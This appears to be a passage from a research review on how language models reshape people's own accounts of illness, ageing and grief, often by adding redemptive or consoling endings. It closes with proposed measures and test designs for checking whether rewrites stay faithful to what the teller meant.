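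But the stories did not always present older people as heroes. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to code the stories, and it recorded a younger character helping the protagonist in about 55 per cent of those about older adults, and someone of the same age helping in only 8 per cent. In one of Gemini's stories, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad". Older protagonists solved the main problem themselves in 46 per cent of their stories and younger ones in 57 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

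The prompts were ambiguous. "Generate a 500 word story about online banking for an older adult" could mean a story about an older person or one for an older person to read. A model that took it the second way might write something reassuring and instructive, with a patient grandchild explaining the app. The researchers also give examples of the "despite her age" pattern without counting them, and no older readers judged the stories. Still, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 are much newer than the models that posed as disabled people, so this kind of praise has not entirely disappeared from newer models' writing.

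### Help with real accounts of illness

There is much less evidence about models that help ill people tell their own stories. A search of research preprints found no study of this for cancer, though medical journals may contain one. *Topic-aware Large Language Models for Summarizing the Lived Healthcare Experiences* (2025) includes model-written summaries of people's accounts of cancer diagnosis and treatment, but those people had not asked for the model's help.

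In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients reported in diaries and interviews that they used language models to put symptoms into words before an appointment and to make the most of a hurried consultation. This sort of help favours clear, relevant facts, so the model may be less likely to add an uplifting ending. However, patients may leave out whatever does not sound medical.

In the closest study, by Goel and colleagues, each participant brought a situation in which they had struggled to explain their chronic illness to someone. Many already used AI to organise and recall what had happened, or to rehearse a difficult conversation and predict the other person's reaction. They also turned to people with similar illnesses for a different kind of support. Some came to trust a model over time without relying on it for everything.

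The researchers' trial tool began with a conversation about the illness, then listed the statements it had extracted and asked the person to approve each one before storing it. This lets the person reject a statement such as "has learned to stay positive" before it can shape a draft. The study did not count how often the tool proposed such statements, or examine whether its drafts presented ongoing illness as something the person had overcome.

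Some participants in the study by Yang and colleagues made a complaint about cheerfulness similar to Ehrenreich's. GPT-4o had followed instructions to make accounts of stress more constructive, and one participant said the new version "feels too positive, making my dark side seem even darker". Another said such text could create unrealistic expectations or make her feel inadequate. Their accounts were not specifically about illness, but a patient who reads a braver version of their story could easily feel the same way, because the text describes how someone in their position is supposed to cope.

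An overcoming story can also do practical harm. Goel and colleagues point out that getting adjustments at work or disability support depends partly on whether other people believe the person's account of their illness. If someone with multiple sclerosis asks a chatbot to help them request shorter working days, and the draft says, "I have never let my illness hold me back," that sentence gives the employer a reason to refuse.

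## Grief: closure, consolation and unresolved loss

Readers often expect a story about a death to end with the mourner at peace. Many psychologists who study bereavement no longer think that grief has to end, so an account may be complete even if the mourner is still grieving. There is far less evidence on what language models do with accounts of grief than on how they portray disability, and most of the evidence on grief concerns replies to mourners rather than help with their stories.

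### Stages, closure and lessons

The best-known template is the five stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. The psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described them in 1969 after interviewing dying patients, and they later became a popular account of how survivors mourn. As a plot, anger comes near the beginning and acceptance at the end, so someone who is still angry three years after a death appears to be stuck, even if they have good reason to be angry.

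A story can also end with closure alone, as when the mourner scatters the ashes or finally reads a letter and the grief is over. In another common plot, the mourner learns a lesson from the death, such as to value family. This is a redemption sequence, and it may be true, as in McAdams's example of the woman whose father's death renewed her family ties.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reviews grief research to understand people who lose an AI companion. It notes that stage models of grief are culturally influential but assume steady progress towards closure. The theory of continuing bonds, by contrast, holds that a relationship with someone who has died can last and change through memories, rituals, objects and stories. On this view, a widow who talks to her late husband every evening is not necessarily failing to let go.

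The dual process model, by the psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut, describes mourners as moving back and forth between facing the loss and dealing with daily life and the changes the death has brought. In this model, both facing grief and taking time away from it are part of coping.

The invented shopkeeper from earlier sections, whose brother died after a hospital sent him home twice, does both. The shop is open, and the shopkeeper doesn't sleep. If a model tidied the account by putting the sleepless nights first and the shop last, it would keep every fact but make the movement back and forth look like a recovery.

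### Accounts that end with the loss

*Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026) includes a woman's first-person account of a miscarriage in the first three months of pregnancy. Her husband holds her hand and says, "Everything will be okay," but she writes that the wound has only grown deeper, and ends by calling the loss "a permanent scar on my life". The paper uses the account as a request for advice and does not test how models rewrite it. However, a model could misrepresent what she believes just by ending the account at her husband's words, even if it quoted him accurately.

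Some losses also lack a clear end. Psychologists call a loss ambiguous when, for example, a relative is missing, or is alive but greatly changed by dementia. An account that ended in closure would express a certainty the teller does not have.

Mourners may have softened their accounts before a model sees them. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) reports that bereaved people often hide their continuing bonds with the dead from friends and family, for fear of seeming unhealthy or bad at grieving. If a widow does write that she talks to her dead husband, a model that changes this to "I carry him in my heart" makes it more conventional and removes something she may have found hard to admit.

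None of this research rules out finding peace or lessons in a loss. The psychologist Robert Neimeyer takes a different approach, which he calls meaning reconstruction, and stresses that mourners can help to shape the story of their loss. A model could also err in the other direction, by keeping a mourner in sorrow. For example, a bereaved person who wants to write about a good holiday doesn't need the model to add a paragraph about the loss. Kim and Park interviewed members of online pet-loss groups and found that taking part could hold people in their grief, which they call "compulsory grief" (cited in *Afterglow*, Shi and DiFranzo's 2026 design study of pet memorials).

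Recent models can repeat some of these ideas when asked for advice. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested which mental health treatments models recommend. In that test, Grok 4.5 told a simulated patient with ordinary bereavement that grief has no "fixed timeline" and suggested counselling. But as with overcoming stories, good advice is weak evidence of how a model would end a mourner's essay.

### Vauhini Vara's nine attempts

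Vauhini Vara's essay "Ghosts", published in The Believer in 2021, is the fullest published record of a model continuing a mourner's own account. Vara, a novelist and journalist, had always avoided writing about her older sister's death from cancer when both were in college. She used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT that predicted how a text would continue.

Vara typed an opening and let GPT-3 finish the story. She then deleted its words, added more of the truth and tried again. Vara explains in *Ghosts* that she and her editor changed the model's text only by adding paragraph breaks and shortening a few of the stories.

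| Version | What Vara added | How GPT-3 continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her sister's diagnosis | The sister recovers and plays lacrosse again |
| 2 | The death, and Vara's grief | The narrator runs across America for a children's cancer charity |
| 3 | Going back to college and feeling like a ghost | A stranger in the library declares his love |
| 4 | Her sister's appearances in her dreams | Therapy fails, and the narrator never stops hurting |
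| 5 | A dream in which the death was a misunderstanding, and her life now | The narrator recalls only dark eyes and long, thin fingers |
| 6 | Her sister's laugh and bossiness, and how the illness changed her | The sister walks barefoot, jokes about burnt spaghetti and dies |
| 7 | A quarrel as they drove past a cemetery | The sister takes the narrator's hand in the car |
| 8 | A time when their parents nearly separated | The narrator lists what she has lost, then the text starts to repeat itself |
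| 9 | A recording her sister left, and things her sister taught her | "Once upon a time, she taught me to exist" |

The first result supports the idea that models fall back on a template when they have too little information. Vara had told GPT-3 only that her teenage sister had cancer, and recovery is a reasonable guess from that. Its last line was "She's doing great now". In an essay excerpted by RealClearInvestigations, Vara says the line "gutted me". After she added the death, GPT-3 never again wrote that her sister had recovered.

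In the second version, which included one more fact, GPT-3 kept the death but still gave it a purpose immediately, first by having the narrator decide to become a doctor and then through the charity runs. This resembles what Frank called a quest story, although it soon turns into an account of a training run in New York.

In the fourth version, GPT-3's narrator rejects the redemptive ending. The narrator would like to claim to have become stronger and wiser, but adds, "I would be lying." Vara's part of the text was still under 100 words long, so the amount of information she gave can't fully explain the change. She had just written that she felt like a ghost, and the bleak tone may have mattered as much as the facts. Vara's explanation is that her first sentence was rather stock and GPT-3 matched it, and that the model's writing became more honest when hers did.

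### A tender memory that never happened

By the seventh version, Vara had written several hundred words, and GPT-3 produced its most consoling scene. At a red light on the way home from the beach, the sister takes the narrator's hand and holds it for a long time. The scene reconciles the sisters after their quarrel about the cemetery.

The moment GPT-3 described never happened. In *The Intractable Courtship Between AI Language Models and Writers*, an excerpt from her 2025 book *Searches*, Vara says she can't easily imagine it, because she and her sister "were never so sentimental". She thinks the line attracted her as "a kind of wish fulfillment". After she supplied more of the truth, GPT-3 had stopped inventing a recovery but still invented tenderness. Yet in a 2023 essay quoted by Longreads in *Confessions of a Viral AI Writer* (2023), Vara judged that GPT-3 had written the best lines in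 "Ghosts", which shows that a mourner can admire a consoling sentence while knowing it is false.

Other mourners may be unable to tell whether a generated memory is false. *The Dead Did Not Say That* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a Fudan University study of 26 people who had spent at least a month talking to chatbots that imitated their dead. One woman showed a photograph to a simulation of her grandmother, which described a windy day and a quarrel over a scarf. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the scene or the chatbot had made it up. A tool that asks mourners to confirm each memory in a draft would catch Vara's false memory, but might not catch this one if it was invented.

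"Ghosts" is one writer's literary experiment with a model that OpenAI replaced years ago. Vara changed the facts, length and tone of the openings together and published one continuation of each, though GPT-3 could have produced many others. Someone could easily repeat the experiment with a current model by running each of the nine openings a hundred times and counting how often the sister recovers, the narrator finds a purpose or the grief eases.

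Vara's later attempts with ChatGPT produced familiar plots and clichés. Sudowrite, a fiction tool that used similar models, turned her darkly comic premise about an alcoholic woman into what she calls "a corny redemption arc". These results would fit the suspicion that preference tuning encourages such endings, but the attempts were informal and involved fiction.

The ninth version does not resolve Vara's grief. She describes herself as happier than many people she knows and also as still a ghost, as the dual process model would lead one to expect. Her sister said she was ready to die, which seemed to give their parents peace, but Vara thought her sister was deluding herself, the family, or both. The original essay nevertheless closed with GPT-3's tribute to what the sister had taught the narrator, though Vara replaced those last lines with her own for the book. Human readers can add a resolution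 too, as when one writing for A Personal Anthology describes the essay as a walk "towards a form of healing".

### Misplaced comfort on Reddit

A model can console a mourner too much even when it does not rewrite the mourner's account. *Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2025) studied replies that were meant to be supportive but did not fit the person's distress. It divided them into three kinds, which can overlap. Dismissive replies imply that the person is overreacting, minimising replies play down the feeling with generic advice, and unrealistic replies promise that everything will work out.

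The researchers collected 745 Reddit posts, each with its highest-rated human reply, and had Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, write another reply to each post. They classed 379 posts from forums on grief and stress as severe, and 366 from advice forums as mild. Two trained annotators labelled every reply without knowing whether a person or the model had written it.

| Replies with this fault | Human, severe | Model, severe | Human, mild | Model, mild |
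|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising | 26.8% | 33.0% | 56.8% | 19.4% |
| Unrealistic | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

The model also gave dismissive replies to severe posts more often than people did (15.4 per cent compared with 7.0 per cent). Wild optimism was rare from both. With the mild posts, people played down the problem far more often than the model did, so the study does not show that models are always worse at comforting people.

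The paper also reports that only 20 per cent of the model's replies to severe posts had none of these faults. That conflicts with its rates for the three faults, which add up to 49 per cent, so at least half of the replies should have had none.

The annotators also chose which of the two replies gave more emotional relief. For mild posts, they chose the model's reply 65.8 per cent of the time. For severe posts, they chose the human reply about half the time and the model's 1.6 per cent of the time. The percentages given for severe posts do not add up to 100.

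The results on severe posts are uncertain for several reasons. The annotators agreed only modestly about which replies to these posts were faulty (a kappa of about 0.3, compared with nearly 0.9 for mild posts). The human replies were those that Reddit users had rated highest, while the model had a single attempt. The severe group also mixes bereavement with ordinary stress, so the figures do not describe grief alone.

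Almajed and ALdayel recorded whether replies presented the trouble as a chance to grow, as temporary, or in some other positive light. Many of the model's replies offered no positive view. Those that did relied heavily on the idea that the distress would pass, while growth was less common and gratitude rare, so the consolation was closer to closure than to a lesson. People answering severe posts more often mentioned a similar experience of their own.

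The researchers tuned two somewhat larger models on supportive replies with either strong or weak emotional reactions. The models trained on strong reactions played down people's concerns more often than those trained on weak ones. This result is tentative because an error-prone automated classifier labelled the replies.

Newer models have a related weakness. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models in short simulated conversations on seven subjects, including grief. Leading models scored lowest on holding back advice when appropriate. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a ten-point scale, but an instruction to listen rather than solve the problem raised its score by 3.46 points. Other models simulated the distressed person and scored the replies, and their scores matched human judgements only loosely. A model that holds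 back advice can also still tell a mourner that time heals. But the result suggests that a plain instruction could considerably change how a model responds to grief.

### From the reply into the draft

A reply and a rewritten story differ in who appears to be speaking. If a chatbot tells the shopkeeper, "Your brother would be proud of you," the shopkeeper can ignore it or disagree. If the chatbot writes "I know my brother would be proud of me" into the draft, the shopkeeper is making the claim, and relatives who read it will assume it was sincere.

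A shopkeeper might describe a death to a chatbot, receive some comfort, and a few messages later ask it to turn the conversation into an essay. The model usually writes from the whole exchange, including its own replies. Unless it keeps those replies separate from the shopkeeper's messages, a phrase it offered as sympathy can appear in the essay as the shopkeeper's belief. The shopkeeper may also have answered "I suppose so" out of politeness, which the model could take as agreement.

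In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts about mental health, users described getting emotional support from ChatGPT and using it to put disorganised thoughts into clear language and draft messages for difficult conversations. The analysis does not trace any comforting phrase from a reply into a draft. A mourner who wants to keep such phrases out of their writing could start a new chat for it and paste in only their own words.

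Forgiveness is a particularly difficult kind of comfort. Shi and DiFranzo warn that when an AI memorial speaks as a dead pet, a comforting reply "may also claim authority to forgive". They used a survey of 57 people and discussions with 20 bereaved pet owners to develop their memorial, but did not test whether such replies change how people describe a death. Their point also applies to stories about people. Someone who writes that they missed their mother's last phone call may want readers to know they feel guilty. A model that added "I know she forgave me" would be granting forgiveness on the mother's behalf.

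### Obituaries, eulogies and missing tests

People already use language models to write obituaries. The marketing head of Passare, which makes software for funeral homes, said its AI tool had written tens of thousands of them, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Joe.My.God. (2025). Marketplace's *When ChatGPT writes your obituary* (2026) features Donna Guthrie, who had just turned 80 and asked ChatGPT to write her own.

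Some services ask for much more detail than Vara first gave GPT-3. Deseret News (2025) describes one that asks 110 questions for an obituary, including some about the person's mannerisms and perfect day. Such answers should make the text less generic. *Origin Stories and Final Words*, from digitalwidow, a newsletter for the bereaved, suggests that mourners give the model notes on the person's quirks and favourite phrases. It also suggests notes on "what they taught you", which invites a lesson.

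A search found only one test of models on obituaries, in *QUDsim* (2025), which compares how models organise their texts. The prompt gave only a name and a date of death, so the test can't show whether models keep the framing of a family's account. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. A test with real families would need human-written obituaries for comparison, because people also leave out quarrels and praise the dead.

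The search found no tests on eulogies, or on accounts of pregnancy loss or suicide. Good's *Mourner can't believe best friend's family sobbed at funeral home's "handwritten" song* reports one complaint about the funeral of a man who died by suicide. His best friend was disgusted by an obituary and song that ChatGPT seemed to have written, while the family wept over them. The story shows that mourners can disagree about such a text, but it doesn't show whether the text changed what anyone had said about the death.

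The search found no large comparisons or reader panels on bereavement like those in disability research. Apart from the life-story summaries that left out a brother's death, the main direct evidence on mourners' own stories is Vara's essay. In it, the same model invented a recovery and also wrote a narrator who refused to claim one.

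## How to measure fidelity to the teller's framing

Measuring how often models change the meaning of personal accounts would require accounts whose tellers have explained what they meant, several rewrites of each, and a way to count the changes. Parts of such a test already exist, since psychologists code life stories for redemption and computer scientists compare texts and check facts. But the usual automated checks often miss a change of framing.

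### Accurate, similar texts with a different meaning

A retelling can change who is to blame without contradicting any statement in the source, so a fact check may miss the change. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three small commercial models retell about 2,000 news articles, both as summaries and as stories told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim or a neutral observer. Other models judged whether each retelling distorted who did what to whom, and whether the narrator's viewpoint justified the change.

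Excluding articles about neutral events, 562 of 1,445 stories did not contradict the article. The judges detected a distortion of responsibility in 34 per cent of these, though two judges agreed that there was a distortion in only 27 stories. For example, one article reported that a man in Cagliari persuaded his ex-partner to come to his home and allegedly raped her. In the retelling, their conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". This wording does not contradict the article, but it omits who allegedly committed the assault.

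These distortions were rare in summaries, so asking for a story seems to have encouraged them. Of those that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction, about two-thirds reduced the perpetrator's responsibility. The sources were news articles rather than personal accounts, and the narrators were assigned, but a story about a hospital's mistake could reduce the hospital's responsibility in the same way.

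Embedding similarity has a different weakness. Software converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score for two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. A whole account usually gets one vector, so changing one clause about who was at fault may hardly affect it. Van Nuenen's rewrites added hindsight but still scored between 0.84 and 0.90 against their sources.

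*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives an example of two chatbot answers with a similarity score of 0.852, although people rated their overall similarity at only 2 out of 5. Comparing the answers sentence by sentence agreed better with people's judgements of shared meaning than comparing them whole. *What Are We Actually Decoding* (2026), a study of turning brain recordings into language, warns that embedding scores can barely fall when a detail is dropped or a negative is reversed. In that study, fixed text that ignored the brain recordings still received some credit for similarity.

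A low similarity score is a useful warning that a rewrite has drifted from its source. A high score is weak evidence that the framing survived, because sentences with nearly identical wording can have opposite meanings, as in "I have forgiven them" and "I haven't forgiven them."

### Six measures of framing

The first step is to divide the source account and the rewrite into statements that each make one claim. "The first doctor said it was stress, so it took two years to get the right drugs" makes three claims: what the doctor said, how long it took to get the right drugs, and that the first caused the second. The causal link needs its own entry because an editor can remove it and keep both facts.

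| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Source statements missing from the rewrite ÷ all source statements | Softened wording, and which statements mattered most |
| Unsupported additions | Rewrite statements without support in the source ÷ all rewrite statements | Changes of order or emphasis, and single loaded words |
| Tone of the ending | Rating of the rewrite's ending − rating of the source's ending | Changes earlier in the story, and the reason for the tone |
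| Blame and cause | Source claims about blame or cause that the rewrite removes, weakens or reassigns ÷ all such claims | Blame that the teller only implied |
| Redemption gained or lost | Non-redemptive accounts that become redemptive ÷ all non-redemptive accounts, and the reverse for losses | Other templates, such as closure or a return to normal, and lessons made stronger or weaker |
| Teller's verdict | Rewrites that the teller says keep the intended meaning ÷ all rewrites the teller judged | Changes the teller does not notice or is too polite to mention |

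Researchers have already automated something like the omission measure. In *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023), people read stories and then recalled them, and a language model scored which clauses each person had remembered. The researchers checked its scoring against their own. The same method could score a rewrite instead of a recalled version, but the scorer would need strict rules for softened statements. For example, it would need to record a loss when someone wrote "they lied to me" and the rewrite mentions only "poor communication".

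The categories that Park and colleagues used for news would also suit blame and cause in life stories. A coder can check whether a retelling omits who committed a harmful act, swaps perpetrator and victim, separates a cause from its effect, or presents a disputed claim as fact. The last would happen if "the consultant told me I was fine" became "I was fine".

The codes also have to cover things that went badly. According to *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span*, McAdams's manual for coding agency and communion (roughly, mastery and closeness to others) counts only satisfied needs. The study added matching codes for unfulfilled needs, such as trying and failing to master something. Without these codes, a rewrite could leave out every failed attempt to return to work and still get the same score.

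The tone of an ending is the easiest measure to automate, but also the easiest to misread. "At least he can't hurt me now" may contain relief, bitterness or both, so human readers should rate a sample of endings. The tester should also keep the tone score separate from the redemption score, because an ending can be calmer without containing growth, or find some good in a loss and still be very sad.

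### One account and two rewrites

An invented teller with a chronic illness writes:

> My joints started swelling in 2019. The first doctor said it was stress, so it took two years to get the right drugs. On bad days I still can't hold a pan. I gave up my job at the bakery. My sister does my shopping. People ask what I've learned from it. I haven't really learned anything, and I'm tired.

This account makes ten statements, counting the link between the doctor's remark and the delay. Rewrite A, also invented, is shorter and smoother:

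> My joints started swelling in 2019, and it took two years to get the right drugs. On bad days I still can't hold a pan. I gave up my job at the bakery, and my sister does my shopping. People ask what I've learned from it, but I haven't really learned anything. I'm tired.

Rewrite B keeps the doctor but changes the end:

> My joints started swelling in 2019. The first doctor said it was stress, so it took two years to get the right drugs. On bad days I still can't hold a pan, and I gave up my job at the bakery. My sister does my shopping, which has brought us closer. People ask what I've learned from it. I'm tired, but I've learned to be grateful for small things.

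The tone ratings in the table are invented and run from −2 (very bleak) to +2 (very hopeful). The source's ending is rated −2.

| Measure | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|
| Source statements omitted | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Rewrite statements without support | 0 of 8 | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Change in tone of the ending | 0 | +3 |
| Claims about blame or cause lost | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
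| Redemption | None gained | Gained |

Rewrite A leaves out the doctor and makes the two-year delay look like bad luck. It would still pass a fact check, because every statement in it is true, and it would also pass a test that looked only for happy endings. Rewrite B turns the sister's shopping into a benefit of the illness and replaces "Nothing, really" with a lesson. A careful fact check should catch the lesson, which contradicts the teller, but it might accept the closeness to the sister as a reasonable guess.

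Averaging these measures into one score would hide the difference between the two rewrites. B looks more faithful if only omissions are counted, but most tellers who wrote "Nothing, really" would presumably object to it more.

The table has no row for the teller's verdict because only the teller can supply it. The same person might accept A in a letter asking an employer for shorter hours, where the first doctor hardly matters, but reject it in a complaint to the clinic. The tester therefore has to find out what the text is for before judging whether it is faithful.

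Anyone can do this exercise by hand with their own account. Listing the statements before reading the rewrite works best, because a fluent rewrite can make it hard to remember what the original contained.

### Accounts, prompts and baselines

A full test could recruit 200 people who have written about illness, disability, bereavement or hardship. Some of their accounts should be redemptive and others not, because a test with only bleak accounts could detect redemption that models add but not redemption that they remove. It also could not distinguish a model that favours hope from one that alters every ending at random.

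After writing an account, and before seeing any rewrite of it, each teller would answer questions about who or what caused the trouble, whether anyone was to blame, whether anything good came of it, how things stand now, and what a rewrite must not change. The questions must come after the writing because asking about good outcomes beforehand could lead people to add some to their accounts.

Each model would then receive every account with several prompts. Van Nuenen's three (improve the story, rewrite it, and improve it while preserving the author's voice) are worth reusing so that results from newer models can be compared with the old ones. A request to correct only spelling and grammar would show what happens when the model has little freedom. Two more prompts could ask the model to summarize the account in one paragraph and to turn brief notes into a full story. Another could tell the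 model not to add lessons, hope or blame, to test whether a plain instruction is enough to prevent these additions.

A model can produce different rewrites from the same prompt, so each combination needs several runs. When van Nuenen repeated the rewriting three times for 50 stories, the measures of style were fairly consistent, with a median reliability of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A sentence about growth may be less predictable, since it can appear in one run and not in the next. Five runs would show whether a model adds such a sentence to a few accounts nearly every time or to many accounts occasionally. The analysis must not count five rewrites of one account as five independent tellers.

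Researchers should also compare the models with human editors who work on some of the same accounts from the same instructions, much as Abdulhai and colleagues compared models' essay revisions with students' own. If the editors also turn "Nothing, really" into a lesson, the problem comes partly from common ideas about good writing.

The tellers would also revise their own accounts after a few days without a model. People's second versions can be more positive even when they write every word themselves, as in The House with a Million Windows. Without this baseline, a tester can't tell how much of the change in a model's version would have happened anyway.

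Coders should not know whether a text is a source account, a model's rewrite or a person's rewrite. Some texts will be recognizable by their style, so the coders could also record their guesses, and the tester could check whether their codes depend on those guesses. Before looking at any results, the tester should write down which measure matters most and how big a difference would count as important.

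With three models, three prompts and five runs, 200 accounts produce 9,000 rewrites, too many for people to read closely. Zhu and colleagues' human coders spent an average of 12 hours each on 21 interviews. More realistically, people could code a random sample of perhaps 900 short rewrites, and software could code the rest once the tester knows how often the software agrees with the human coders. A reader without a research budget could start with 20 accounts, one model and one prompt, which would be too few to estimate a rate precisely but enough to reveal a problem that affects half of all rewrites.

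### Counting redemption with an imperfect coder

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model rewrites 200 accounts once each, of which 120 are non-redemptive and 80 are redemptive. A coder finds redemption in the rewrites of 30 of the 120 non-redemptive accounts, a gain rate of 25 per cent. The coder finds no redemption in the rewrites of 4 of the 80 redemptive accounts, a loss rate of 5 per cent. The gap between the two rates is 20 percentage points.

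It is better to report both rates than the overall change, because the overall change depends on the mix of accounts the tester collected. Here the number of redemptive texts rises from 80 to 106 (80 − 4 + 30), or from 40 to 53 per cent, but the rise would be smaller if most of the original accounts had been redemptive.

Coders also make mistakes. Suppose this one detects 90 per cent of the texts that really are redemptive and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that are not. If *p* is the true share of non-redemptive accounts that gained redemption, the coder should flag:

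0.90*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)

Setting this equal to the observed 0.25 and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.1875, or about 19 per cent

About 10 of the 30 apparent gains would then be false positives, and the coder would have missed two or three real gains. With only 120 accounts, chance leaves a range of roughly 9 to 28 per cent around the corrected figure, even if the coder's error rates are exactly right.

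The losses need the same correction. A coder who misses 10 per cent of redemptive texts would report about 8 losses among 80 accounts even if the model had kept every redemptive ending. This coder reported only 4, so the formula gives a loss rate of about −6 per cent, which is impossible. A result this low would happen by chance about one time in eleven, or the coder may be better at spotting redemption in these texts than in those used to measure the error rates. Either way, these figures provide no evidence that the model removed any redemption.

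The correction depends on the source accounts being labelled correctly, so the tellers should confirm the labels. If the coder had labelled the sources too, they would have mistakenly put some redemptive accounts in the non-redemptive group. Any redemption the coder then recognised in the rewrites of those accounts would be wrongly counted as the model's addition.

The error rates must also come from the same kind of text as the text being coded. "This journey taught me gratitude" is easier to spot than a teller's understated "I do ring my brother more now", so a coder may detect redemption more often in models' prose than in people's. To check this, the tester could measure the error rates separately for model rewrites, human edits and unchanged accounts.

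Human editing provides a baseline for the model's result. If the same coder flagged 18 of the 120 accounts (15 per cent) after human editing, the model's rate would be 10 percentage points higher. If the coder's error rates are the same for both sets of edits, the corrected difference is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5 points.

### How well people and software code redemption

Trained coders can agree fairly well when scoring redemption. The two coders in Sagi and Jones's study of schoolteachers reached an agreement of 0.836 after several rounds of practice. In *Can a Commercial Video Game Prevent Depression*, graduate students applied a yes-or-no rule, with extra points for further benefits, to memories about five lines long. They reached only 0.67, perhaps because such short texts require more guessing.

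Agreement figures can also overstate how much coders agreed on their own. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how models respond to pushy users, reports agreement among human coders of 0.46 at first and 0.79 after one person had ruled on the disagreements. The paper says the higher figure mostly reflects how consistent that person's rulings were. Researchers testing how models handle life stories should therefore report agreement from before any discussion or rulings.

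Sagi and Jones also built an automatic index of redemption. It scores a sentence higher the more its words resemble lists of positive and virtuous terms, and the less they resemble lists of negative and immoral ones. In a redemptive story, the index should rise from beginning to end. It rose in 33 of the 46 accounts that people had labelled redemptive, but also in 23 of the 47 that they had not.

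The index was designed to compare groups of stories, and on average it rose more in the redemptive group. If used to classify single stories, it would correctly flag 72 per cent of redemptive accounts and wrongly flag 49 per cent of the others. With these rates, the correction formula would again give a negative estimate for the invented test, where the coder flagged only 25 per cent of the rewrites.

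The redemptive accounts differed from the others mainly in how negative and immoral language declined, not in how positive language increased. A model could therefore raise the index by replacing grim words with milder ones near the end, without adding any growth to the account. The index also ignores word order and doesn't detect sarcasm. It rated a teacher's remark about looking forward "to graduating with scads of debt" as fairly positive.

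Counting words from a dictionary is a weak substitute for human coding. In *A Comparison of Human Narrative Coding of Redemption and Automated Linguistic Analysis*, Weston, Cox and colleagues (2016) compared human coding with a standard word-counting program in 158 interviews and 242 stories collected online. Human-coded redemption was only modestly related to some of the program's categories, and the broader language patterns in one sample did not appear in the other.

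Language models can take context into account, but early results are mixed. In *HEART-felt Narratives*, Shen, Mire and colleagues (2024) had two experts and GPT-4 rate 50 personal stories. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| What they rated | Agreement between the experts | GPT-4 and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic tone | 0.49 | 0.51 |
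| Resolution of the main conflict | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| The narrator's evaluations | 0.26 | −0.10 |

GPT-4 was about as good as a second expert at identifying tone and resolution, but worse than chance at identifying evaluations, which contain most of the teller's framing. It tended to mislabel emotional reactions as opinions. The experts did not agree much with each other about evaluations either, so their judgments are an unreliable standard for testing newer models.

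*Applying Large Language Models to Characterize Public Narratives* (2025) reports better results from a model that followed a detailed codebook written with experts. The model scored 0.80 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But the comparison covered only eight narratives, and the codes were for stories meant to move others to public action.

### NarraBench and the round-trip test

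Existing tests of how well models understand stories offer useful questions but few ready-made measures. In *NARRABENCH*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) listed 50 tasks involved in understanding a narrative and searched for tests of each. They found 78 tests, half of them without available data, and estimated that the usable ones covered about 27 per cent of the tasks. Two dealt with a story's moral, but none covered what caused events or evaluative language, both of which are central to framing.

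Their list pairs each task with a question, such as "What is the moral of the story?" or "What caused this event?" A coder could answer these questions separately for the source account and the rewrite, then compare the answers. The coder must be able to answer that there is no moral, as the woman with swollen joints would.

In NarraBench, Hamilton and colleagues treat a story's morals and causes as matters on which readers can reasonably differ, and criticise existing tests because nearly all accept only one right answer. When people tell their own life stories, the teller's answers take priority, though other readers' answers show what the text conveys to them. NarraBench measures understanding, but a model could correctly identify a story's moral and still change it in a rewrite.

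The round-trip test comes closer to measuring what survives a rewrite. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) began with personality questionnaires from 290 people. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers into a description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played that person in an invented interview based on McAdams's life story interview, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in the questionnaire from the invented interview alone.

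The recovered scores correlated with the original ones at 0.75 on average. When people take a longer version of the questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, their two sets of scores correlate at about 0.89. When Sonnet scored the descriptions directly, the correlation was 0.88, so turning them into stories kept most of the information.

This result doesn't show that models preserve the framing of real accounts, because the life stories were invented from personality scores and there was no teller's version of events to be faithful to. Correlation also can't detect a shift that affects all stories equally, such as a tendency to push them all towards redemption. If a model made every story one point more optimistic on a five-point scale, the order of the tellers would not change, and the correlation could still be perfect.

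Wigler and colleagues found that leading models, when given no personality to imitate, defaulted to a character with almost the highest possible honesty and conscientiousness and very little emotionality. Giving the models personality descriptions only partly overcame these defaults. A frightened or resentful teller may therefore be further from a model's default than a composed one, though the study did not test this on real accounts.

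The method could still be adapted. The tellers would answer the questions about blame, cause and good outcomes, and a model would rewrite their accounts. A reader who sees only the rewrite would then predict each teller's answers. The tester should report the correlation between the tellers' answers and the reader's predictions, along with the average shift for each question. Another reader should do the same with the original accounts, because even those may not make the teller's view clear.

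### Models that judge other models

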